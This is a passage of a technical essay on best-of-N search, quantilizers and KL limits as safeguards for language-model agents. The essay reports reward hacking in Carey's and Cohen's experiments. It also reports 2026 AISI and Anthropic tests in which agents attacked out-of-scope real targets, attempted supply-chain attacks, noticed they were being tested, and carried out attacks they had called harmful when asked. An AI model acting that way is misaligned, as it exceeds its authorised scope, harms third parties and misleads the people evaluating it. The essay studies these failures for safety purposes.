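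Other measures lie between the average and the worst case. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives limits for the Rényi divergences, a family of measures with a parameter α. A higher α gives more weight to large probability ratios, and α = 1 gives the KL divergence. For best-of-100, the limit is 3.6 nats at α = 1, 3.9 at α = 2 and about 4.35 at α = 10. As α increases further, the limit approaches ln 100, or about 4.6, the logarithm of the largest possible ratio.

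### Picking at random or taking the top scorer

Nobody can list every action a language model might propose, so a quantilizer also has to work from samples. It can draw N candidates and pick one at random from the best m. Each candidate then has at most a 1/m chance of being chosen, so the expected hidden cost is at most N/m times that of the base distribution. This is Taylor's limit, since m/N is the fraction q. Best-of-N is the case m = 1, so its expected hidden cost is at most N times that of the base distribution.

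Drawing more samples raises the limit on how often best-of-N returns an unacceptable answer, but not the limit for a quantilizer. If the proposer writes such an answer once in 100,000 draws, a quantilizer that chooses at random among the best ten of 100 candidates returns it with a probability of at most 0.01%. Choosing among the best 1,000 of 10,000 candidates leaves that limit unchanged, because the extra samples only locate the top tenth more accurately. For best-of-N, moving from 100 to 10,000 candidates raises the limit from 0.1% to almost 10%.

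When both methods have the same limit, best-of-N is less extreme than a quantilizer. An ideal 0.01-quantilizer always picks from the top 1% of the base distribution, but best-of-100 does so only 63% of the time, because often none of its candidates is that good. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-N beats a random draw from the proposer with probability at most N/(N + 1), or 99.0% for 100 candidates. An ideal 0.01-quantilizer does so 99.5% of the time. Taylor's optimality theorem implies that the quantilizer has an advantage of this kind. In the earlier example with scores from 0 to 100, the best guarantee is 81 points for best-of-N, with nine candidates, and 86 for the quantilizer.

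Researchers have looked for ways to keep the benefits of a large N without becoming more exposed to the evaluator's mistakes. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) studies Soft Best-of-N, which smooths the rule of taking the top scorer. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) penalizes candidates that are too unlikely under the base distribution. The penalty is based on how much of the selected distribution's probability exceeds M times the base distribution's. This excess is zero for any distribution that makes no output more than M times as likely as the base distribution does, including a quantilizer with q = 1/M. The method's performance is measured by how often people or a strong model would prefer its chosen answer to a typical one. The paper proves that this performance does not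 decline as N grows, provided the reward model usually ranks pairs of typical outputs correctly. A method can do well on this measure and still return a harmful answer once in a thousand decisions.

### Carey's tests in three games

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments where the score (the proxy reward) differs from what the designer wants (the true reward). In each one, he compared a reinforcement learner that maximized the proxy reward, an imitator that learned to copy human demonstrations, and quantilizers that learned to copy only the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward, with q ranging from 0.5 to 0.01.

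| Environment | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Staying up and moving forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

All three reinforcement learners exploited the proxy, getting a high proxy reward and a low true reward. In Mountain Car, the agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. In Hopper, it leaned forward and fell over. In Video Pinball, it trapped the ball between two bumpers, where the ball could bounce and score indefinitely. The quantilizers got a higher true reward than the reinforcement learners in every environment.

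The quantilizers did less well against the imitator. Only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper clearly outperformed it. Quantilizers with a larger q differed little from the imitator in Hopper, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but the results fully support this only for the reinforcement learning baselines.

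The theoretical guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, where the hidden part of the reward can only be a penalty. Yet quantilizing worked best in Hopper, where there was no guarantee. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits worst-case harm but does not guarantee an improvement over imitation. In Hopper, the people whose demonstrations leaned furthest forward also tended to perform better, so copying the top 1% meant copying good runs.

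The number of demonstrations may also have mattered. The top 1% was about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. Carey notes that the quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution, and that a network trained on the selected samples only approximates its target distribution. A search over a language model's proposals avoids this approximation because it carries out one of the sampled proposals directly. The tests provide some evidence that staying close to demonstrations prevents the worst exploitation of a flawed score, but little evidence about how a language model would behave under best-of-N.

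### Whether power and risk rise together

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that quantilizing gains power only by losing safety, and does so very inefficiently. This can be quantified by measuring selection in bits, where each halving of q adds one bit. Choosing the best of 100 candidates amounts to about 6.6 bits, and choosing from 1,000 adds only another 3.3.

The limits on power and risk rise by the same factor, but they start from different levels. Suppose the proposer completes a task in 5% of its attempts and does something unacceptable in 0.001%. If the evaluator reliably recognizes success, 100 candidates raise the success rate to 99.4%, while the probability of an unacceptable result stays at or below 0.1%. For most purposes, that gain is worth the added risk. But if the proposer succeeds only once in a million attempts, the system needs about a million candidates for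 a 63% chance of success. The limit on the probability of an unacceptable result is then 1,000%, so it guarantees nothing. The objection is therefore strong for tasks far beyond the proposer's usual ability but weak for tasks it already completes occasionally.

Taylor proposed a variant, targeted-impact quantilization, to improve the trade-off. According to MIRI, it requires low impact only within a restricted domain. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* finds no clear source for the improvement, since the resulting procedure seems the same as ordinary quantilizing.

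A commenter on the post adds that the guarantee disappears unless each action's hidden cost has an upper limit, and the author doubts that anyone could find a useful one. The theorem itself requires only a finite average cost under the base distribution. But a developer who knows how rare unacceptable actions are, and not how bad they can get, cannot calculate that average. They would still know the maximum probability of harm, but not how much harm to expect.

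To save compute, another comment suggests training a second model on the filtered outputs, so that the developer generates the extra samples only once. *BOND* describes a method of this kind, which trains a model to match the best-of-N distribution. The trained model needs just one sample per answer, but it only approximates that distribution, so the factor of N is no longer a strict limit.

### Whether a quantilizer is a maximizer with short descriptions

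Another critic argues that quantilizers are a disguised form of an older idea, an optimizer that can output only a limited number of bits. According to the critic, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ scores about as well as a perfect maximizer restricted to strategies that can be described in at most n bits, apart from a small constant number of bits. Researchers at MIRI had already considered restricting an AI system's outputs and found this unsatisfactory, so the critic regards quantilizers as a failure.

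If the base distribution favors short descriptions, a strategy that can be described in n bits has a base probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with q slightly below that probability must therefore do at least as well as that strategy. Conversely, a program can generate a long pseudo-random list of strategies from the base distribution, and at least one of the first 2ⁿ or so will probably be in the top 2⁻ⁿ fraction. An optimizer needs only about n bits to specify that strategy's position in the list, so it can do as well as a typical strategy from the quantilizer's top fraction.

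This equivalence is about the score, but Taylor's guarantee is about the harm that the score leaves out. A maximizer with short descriptions always takes the same top strategy. If that strategy has a base probability of 1 in 100,000, the maximizer makes it 100,000 times more likely, while a quantilizer with q = 1/128 can make it at most 128 times more likely.

The first half of the argument also assumes a base distribution in which short descriptions are common. A safety-trained proposer may very rarely write a command to delete a directory, even though the command is only a few characters long. The second half amounts to best-of-N with a fixed list of random draws. If a developer drew a new list for every decision, no strategy's probability could rise by more than a factor equal to the length of the list. That protection would come from the distribution that produced the list, and the shortness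 of the descriptions would add nothing to it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyzes agents that pursue a fixed, flawed objective that rewards outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behavior is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe. The paper proves that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. Developers would still have to find that amount, just as they have to choose q or N.

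The objection points to a real danger, because a short command can start a program that optimizes without restriction. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if that step would be bizarre under the base distribution. It would be bizarre for a person reconciling expense claims. But an agent that writes software may start optimizers as part of its normal work, in which case the base distribution offers little protection.

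## How rare unacceptable proposals are

Best-of-N multiplies the proposer's rate of unacceptable proposals, ε, by at most N, so the usefulness of this limit depends on how well the developer knows ε. Premise 1 of the confinement argument is that safety training makes ε small. In the earlier example, keeping best-of-100 to one unacceptable decision in 1,000 required a rate of one unacceptable proposal in 100,000, which ordinary tests are far too small to confirm.

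### What a clean test shows

If a tester samples n proposals and the true rate of unacceptable ones is ε, the chance of finding none is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when ε is about 3/n. After 1,000 samples and no unacceptable ones, the tester can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, best-of-100 could return an unacceptable answer in 26% of decisions. Confirming a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean samples.

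A person or program also has to check every sample. At a rate of one in 100,000, a batch of 300,000 samples contains about three unacceptable proposals. An automatic checker that wrongly flags one acceptable proposal in 1,000 would raise about 300 false alarms, making the three hard to find.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Search widens this gap because each decision draws N proposals instead of one.

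### Estimating rates too low to observe

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has looked for ways to estimate the probability of an output that a tester would almost never see. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares two methods, importance sampling and activation extrapolation.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the event is common, and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of input x and q(x) is its probability under the new distribution, then

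probability of the event = average, over draws from q, of p(x)/q(x) where the event occurs and 0 where it does not

Suppose an event occurs on one in a million inputs drawn from a distribution p. The tester finds another distribution, q, under which the event occurs on one input in ten, and each input that triggers it is 100,000 times as likely as under p. A thousand draws from q then contain about 100 events. To correct for their higher likelihood, the tester counts each event as 0.00001, for a total of about 0.001. Dividing by the 1,000 draws gives about one in a million, the event's rate under p.

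This works only if the tester can find inputs that cause the event. ARC gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that produces one particular hash is practically impossible, but anyone can estimate how likely that hash is by treating the outputs as random. Activation extrapolation also needs no examples of the event. The tester records the model's activations (the internal numbers from which the model computes its output) on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the event. ARC's better version splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, so 65,000 recordings yield about four billion artificial ones.

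ARC tested both methods on small language models with one, two or four layers. Each method estimated the probability of a single next token, using only about 65,000 runs of the model. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by activation extrapolation and then ordinary sampling. These tests were very different from estimating how often an agent makes a harmful proposal, though. The input tokens were chosen independently of one another, and the model always wrote its most probable token, so only the inputs were random. A harmful step by an agent may involve hundreds of tokens and depend on everything that came before. ARC acknowledges that if the only worry were a single bad token, a filter could easily block it.

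Jones and colleagues worked with full-size models. Their method starts from the *elicitation probability* of a query, the probability that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. It can be above zero even if the model refused every time the tester asked. A tester can estimate it by sampling many answers. The tester can also calculate the probability of one exact wording from the token probabilities, without the model writing that answer, but this leaves out other wordings that would do the same harm.

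The method then extrapolates from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Let p be the value that a fraction 1/n of queries exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that −ln(−ln p) rises linearly with ln n, at least among the riskiest queries. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies ln p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1% have an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and 0.1% have one above 0.1%. As n goes from 100 to 1,000, ln p goes from −9.2 to −6.9, so the factor is 0.75. Applying this factor twice more gives about 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 2% for the worst of 100,000.

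To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries asking for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all queries, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

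They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice under any of these prompts were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small test had made the bad choice the more likely one.

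These forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. They also assume that later queries resemble the earlier ones, but people trying to misuse a model will change their queries when the first ones fail. The developer of a search system can at least collect data from real situations. The office agent writes 320 proposals per task and carries out 20, so a developer who stores the other 300 has a sample of what the proposer writes in real use. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment as a running measure of how close the model is to the unwanted behavior.

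### Why an average rate is not enough

Jones and colleagues found that the chance of getting at least one harmful answer could become high even when no query produced one often. Sometimes a model instead behaves well in almost every situation and badly in a few. Both patterns can have the same average rate, but selection affects them very differently.

Suppose that on average 0.05% of proposals are unacceptable, and the system uses best-of-100. If the rate is the same in every situation, the chance that at least one of the 100 candidates is unacceptable is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, which limits how often the system can choose an unacceptable proposal. If instead half the proposals are unacceptable in 0.1% of situations and none are in the rest, the average is still 0.05%. The candidates will almost certainly include an unacceptable one in that 0.1% of situations, but the overall limit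 is only about 0.1%.

| | Spread evenly | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Situations with any unacceptable proposals | 100% | 0.1% |
| Rate in those situations | 0.05% | 50% |
| Unacceptable results without selection | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Limit for best-of-100, all situations | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Limit for best-of-100, worst situation | 4.9% | almost 100% |

For a given average, the overall limit is highest when bad proposals are spread evenly across situations, because extra candidates add little risk where a single draw is already likely to be bad. A developer who knows only the average can therefore use 4.9% as a safe upper limit, provided the system meets the same mix of situations as the test.

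That proviso is the weak point when the rate is concentrated. If the developer gives the agent a different job, where dangerous situations make up 10% of the total instead of 0.1%, the average rate rises from 0.05% to 5% and the limit for best-of-100 rises from 0.1% to 10%, even though the proposer has not changed. An attacker who learns how to create the dangerous situation can get an unacceptable candidate into the search practically every time.

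The usual test, which tries each situation once, cannot show whether unacceptable proposals are spread evenly across situations or concentrated in a few. A tester who tries 1,000 situations once each has a 39% chance of seeing at least one unacceptable proposal in either case. Trying 100 situations ten times each leaves the chance at 39% if the rate is even but cuts it to about 10% if the rate is concentrated, because the 100 situations will probably include none of the dangerous ones. It is better to spread the samples over many situations and then sample again wherever an unacceptable proposal appears. If the rate is concentrated, about half of the new samples will also be unacceptable.

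### Rates measured in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 showed how high the rate of unacceptable proposals can be in an unfavorable situation. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well agents could attack simulated computer networks. AISI says it compared seven models on two networks, in 122 runs. Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that agents acted against real targets outside the test in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

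Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the conditions as "deliberately permissive". The agents had access to the live internet, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. According to OpenAI, the instructions specified which networks were in scope, but not how the agents could use the open internet. Unclear instructions and hard tasks may explain some of the behavior. However, Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* quotes AISI saying that some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

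AISI then built a simulation to measure how often models do this. In September it reported results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was about to release when AISI tested it. Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed an attack. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

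A later AISI report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), covers eight models and describes 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a security exercise with a specified target. The model started with a summary of its own failed attempts, which was likely to tempt it beyond the permitted target. There were again no classifiers. The table shows the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the main reason models gave in their written reasoning when they did not.

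| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

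The two models at the bottom, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, both had a rate of zero, but Opus 5.5 usually wrote that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 usually wrote that it would not work. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's dispositions might therefore have a much higher rate.

Low rates are also hard to interpret because some models recognize the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say whether those newer models behave better or just recognize the test more often. GPT-6 Astra's rate may instead be too high. In 89% of runs, it stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might have been more careful if it had believed it was using the real internet.

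Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's simulation, Astra went beyond its target more than four times as often as Sol. Both results could be correct, because each rate applies only to the situations tested. Neither result shows which set of situations is closer to a particular job.

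Anthropic's records show the same thing for a single kind of behavior. Its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts. The scan found those four incidents and nothing else as severe, a rate of one per 120 million transcripts. An earlier scan covered only the roughly 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts in which a model might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one per 47,000. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

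These figures come from different mixes of models. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity for such an action, so the actions would be concentrated in the minority that did. Anthropic considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to conduct a cyberattack, and the large scan is consistent with that.

All of these are rates per run, and a run contains many steps, so they are not estimates of ε. Anthropic came closer to estimating it in an experiment that had Mythos 5 continue many times from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, for five turns each. About 45% of the continuations went outside the intended environment, and signs that the environment was real made no clear difference. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet reliably stopped the original plan. If 45% of single proposals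 were unacceptable at some step, 16 candidates would almost certainly include both acceptable and unacceptable ones, and the result would depend entirely on the evaluator. The rate can also change during a task, because the proposer reads the earlier steps.

Testers can't avoid this work by asking the model what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the record of the July incident to include more and more evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. Six of the seven models tested often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. When the question was only whether the person was real, the gap was clear in three models. Mythos 5 continued the attack in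 3 of 25 runs even when the record included a section saying not to attack. These results are direct evidence against the endorsement version of the confinement argument, because models proposed and carried out steps that they condemned when asked.

AISI and Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers that accompany released models, and Anthropic found that one set of its classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A deployed system would therefore probably do less harm than these rates suggest. But the rates without classifiers are the relevant ones for premise 1, which is about the proposer's trained dispositions, not any added filter.

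No comparable measurements exist for a task like reconciling expense claims. In the tests, the models misbehaved most when they had a hard goal and the permitted ways of reaching it had failed. This suggests that unacceptable proposals in the office task are most likely when no honest search can match a claim to the bank statement.

### What an imitator cannot rule out

Even perfect measurements would cover only situations that somebody has thought to test. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem is worst in new situations. A model trained to imitate trusted people must assign some probability to conduct those people would never show, because its training data does not rule that conduct out. An optimizer can then select for that conduct.

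The proof uses an idealized imitator, based on Solomonoff induction, that considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator acts. A hypothesis whose program is L bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, and its weight then grows or shrinks depending on how well it predicts the demonstrator's actions.

One hypothesis is that the demonstrator is an honest clerk. Another adds a clause saying that after a certain event, which has never happened before, the clerk does whatever earns the most reward. If the clause takes Δ extra bits to describe, the second hypothesis starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. The two make identical predictions until the event occurs, so earlier data can't change the ratio of their weights. The same clause can be added to every hypothesis, so when the event occurs, the imitator gives a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to a switch to seeking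 reward. With Δ = 20, that is about one in a million. An agent trained to stay close to the imitator can wait for the event and then make the switch, which adds about Δ bits, only once, to its KL divergence from the imitator.

The clause is short when the reward and the event are easy to describe. More training data helps only by using up the simple events, which happens very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

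An agent can also have a small KL divergence from the imitator but a large one from the demonstrator. Suppose a clerk never alters a claim, while a model of the clerk does so 1% of the time. The model is a good imitation, since the clerk's KL divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model, but its divergence from the clerk is infinite because it sometimes alters claims, which the clerk never does.

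Solomonoff induction is an idealization that no computer can carry out, and a safety-trained proposer does more than imitate. Safety training could make harmful conduct much rarer than imitation alone would. But it also relies on examples from past situations, which fit the rule "decline until something new happens" as well as they fit "always decline". The theorem probably overstates the probability a real network would assign to the first of these rules, but it gives no reason to think that probability is zero.

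### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of Mixtral, an openly available language model trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward was a small classifier's rating of how positive each of the student's replies sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats per conversation limited how far the agent could move from Mixtral's distribution.

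With 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages as the teacher. The student then sent empty replies, which the classifier rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agent also changed from double to single line spacing to fit more of these exchanges into the conversation. It used most of its 20 nats near the start to establish the pattern, which Mixtral then continued with few additional nats. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same thing with moderate success.

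With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that Mixtral would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent diverged more from human behavior than from Mixtral's model of it, as the theory predicts. Empty messages were at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a low KL divergence per token did not prevent them.

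GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of conversations. It preferred the original Mixtral to the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of pairs and to the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. It preferred the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent in 82.3%. In each comparison, it also judged the less optimized of the two to be more complex and unpredictable.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. In the theory, strategies with nearly the highest reward are simple because they maximize reward, whereas silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this particular reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

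The experiment also tested reinforcement learning, not search. Training can find a rare pattern over many conversations and then make it routine, while best-of-N can return only what appears among N fresh draws. By the earlier formula, choosing once among 16 candidates gives a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats. Reaching 10 nats would require choosing among about 60,000 complete conversations, and reaching 20 nats would require more than a billion. If Mixtral went silent once in 22,000 conversations, best-of-16 would return a silent one at most 0.07% of the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against a modest search, but it shows that a proposer can contain simple, unwanted patterns that its demonstrators would hardly ever have shown.

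### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one from earlier work by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its hypotheses. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

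Suppose two hypotheses about the clerk remain plausible:

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the claim | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Email the claimant | 30% | 39% | 30% |
| Alter the claim | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 10% |

An imitator that averaged the two hypotheses would alter the claim 0.5% of the time. The pessimistic imitator never alters it, because one plausible hypothesis assigns zero probability to the clerk doing so.

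A hypothesis stays in the set as long as its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it. If α is small enough, the correct hypothesis about the demonstrator very probably stays in the set forever. The imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so any agent that stays within a KL budget of the imitator also stays within that budget of the demonstrator. This would also help a search over the imitator's proposals, because the imitator would never propose an action that the demonstrator never takes, no matter how many candidates are sampled.

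The guarantee requires somebody to be available to answer the agent's questions. A smaller α makes the guarantee more secure but keeps more hypotheses in the set, so they disagree more often and the agent asks more often. In an extreme case, every action has a probability of zero and the agent can do nothing by itself. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. The probability of asking therefore falls toward zero, but it may fall slowly. For example, a probability of t^(−0.34) after t steps would satisfy this condition and still be about 0.9% after a million steps.

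Staying close to people also limits how far the agent can surpass them. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman" performance at best. Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a real language model, which is a more immediate obstacle. Training several models and taking the lowest probability among them might be a start, but models with similar training may share a blind spot. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this approach where a catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that the models cover all the hypotheses that matter.

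## How selection at every step adds up

The office agent makes 20 selections in one task, and each one builds on those before it. The limit for a single decision is N × ε, but the limit for the whole task depends on what counts as unacceptable. If one step can be unacceptable by itself, like altering the amount on a claim, the limit grows in proportion to the number of steps. If only the whole trajectory can be unacceptable, the limit grows exponentially with the number of steps and soon becomes too large to be useful.

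### Harm in a single step

Over T steps with N candidates each, the proposer writes T × N proposals. The search can carry out an unacceptable step only if at least one of these proposals is unacceptable, and the chance of that is at most

T × N × ε

With 20 steps, 16 candidates per step and ε = 1 in a million, the limit is 0.032%. For an agent that carried out the first proposal at each step, the limit would be 0.002%, so selection raises it by a factor of 16, the same as in a single decision. If an office ran 1,000 such tasks a day, on average at most one task every three days would include an unacceptable step. For a tree search, T × N becomes the total number of proposals, including those on abandoned branches.

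As with a single decision, the proposals don't have to be independent. But the rate must be at most one in a million in the situations the search reaches, and earlier selections influence which situations those are.

### Harm in the whole trajectory

Some conduct is unacceptable only as a pattern. A clerk may reject one doubtful claim without asking the claimant about it, but doing so with every doubtful claim is unfair to the department.

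The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps and of the environment's responses. Selection leaves the responses alone, but it can multiply the probability of each step by up to N. The probability ratio of the whole trajectory can therefore reach

Nᵀ

With 16 candidates at each of 20 steps, selection can multiply the probability of a pattern by at most 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴. If the proposer would follow a pattern in one task out of a trillion, the limit on that pattern's probability after selection is more than a trillion. Since no probability exceeds 1, the limit rules nothing out.

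The KL divergence also accumulates. Beirami and colleagues analyze a method that applies best-of-N to successive blocks of a text. They describe the effective number of candidates as exponentially larger than N, and expect the divergence to grow linearly with the number of selections. One choice among 16 candidates has a KL divergence of at most about 1.8 nats, so 20 such choices have at most 36.7. A single choice among complete trajectories would need about 24 quadrillion candidates to have the same limit. With 16 candidates at every step, the limit passes 10 nats at the sixth step and 20 nats at the eleventh, the two budgets of Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher.

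*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports upper limits of this kind for a method that selects a block of 16 tokens at a time. As the number of candidates per block rose from 2 to 16, the limit on the KL divergence rose from 2.9 to 27.7 nats, and the method's worst-case reward rose from 0.68 to 1.27. Both KL limits correspond to about 15 selections per answer. The actual divergence may be much smaller.

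### Twenty steps of the same kind

Even an ordinary proposer and a moderate number of candidates can produce a very large shift. Suppose that each step of the office task involves a doubtful claim. One proposal in four is to reject the claim at once, and the other three are to ask the claimant for an explanation. Suppose also that the evaluator gives rejection, the more aggressive option, a higher score, perhaps because it finishes the task sooner.

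Without selection, all 20 steps are aggressive with probability

(1/4)²⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹³

or about 9 in 10 trillion. With 16 candidates per step, the search takes an aggressive step whenever at least one candidate is aggressive. The chance of that is 1 − (3/4)¹⁶, or 99.0%. All 20 steps are then aggressive with probability

0.990²⁰ ≈ 82%

The search needs only 320 proposals to do this.

| Candidates per step | Proposals in the task | Chance that one step is aggressive | Chance that all 20 are |
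|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25% | 9 in 10 trillion |
| 2 | 40 | 44% | 1 in 15 million |
| 4 | 80 | 68% | 0.05% |
| 8 | 160 | 90% | 12% |
| 16 | 320 | 99.0% | 82% |
| 32 | 640 | 99.99% | 99.8% |

No individual step looks unusual, because the proposer often writes aggressive steps and selection makes them only about four times as likely, well below the maximum of 16. But selection makes an unbroken run of aggressive steps about 900 billion times as likely. Longer tasks offer little protection, because the number of candidates needed per step to keep such a run likely grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a task of 40 steps, two or three more candidates per step keep the run's probability near 80%.

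The calculation assumes that the proposer's rate stays at one in four at every step, regardless of earlier steps. But a real proposer reads its earlier steps, and after rejecting ten claims in a row it might continue the pattern or become more careful. The result is sensitive to changes in the rate. If the rate were 10% at every step, the chance of 20 aggressive steps would be 1.7%, and at 5% it would be about 1 in 110,000.

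It also assumes that the evaluator always scores the aggressive kind of step higher. If it does so less consistently, and the search takes an aggressive step 90% of the time, the chance of an unbroken run drops to 12%. However, a pattern of aggressive steps can do harm without being unbroken. The chance of at least 15 aggressive steps out of 20 is about 1 in 260,000 without selection, and 99% when selection takes an aggressive step 90% of the time. An evaluator that gave higher scores to asking the claimant would practically eliminate aggressive runs.

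### Selection among finished trajectories

The same 320 proposals could instead make up 16 complete runs of 20 steps, from which the evaluator picks one. This is best-of-N applied to whole trajectories, so the linear limit applies to them. Choosing among M finished runs raises a pattern's probability from p to at most M × p. For 20 aggressive steps and M = 16, the limit is about 1 in 70 billion, compared with 82% when the evaluator selects at every step. Reaching 82% by choosing among finished runs would take almost two trillion runs.

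Step-level selection has this effect because it discards the ordinary steps before the next step begins, so every new set of candidates extends a run that is already aggressive throughout. When the evaluator chooses among finished runs instead, it has to take a whole run, including any ordinary steps. The most aggressive of 16 runs typically has eight or nine aggressive steps, compared with an average of five for a single run. That is still a change in conduct, but clerks who follow the base distribution would occasionally behave this way.

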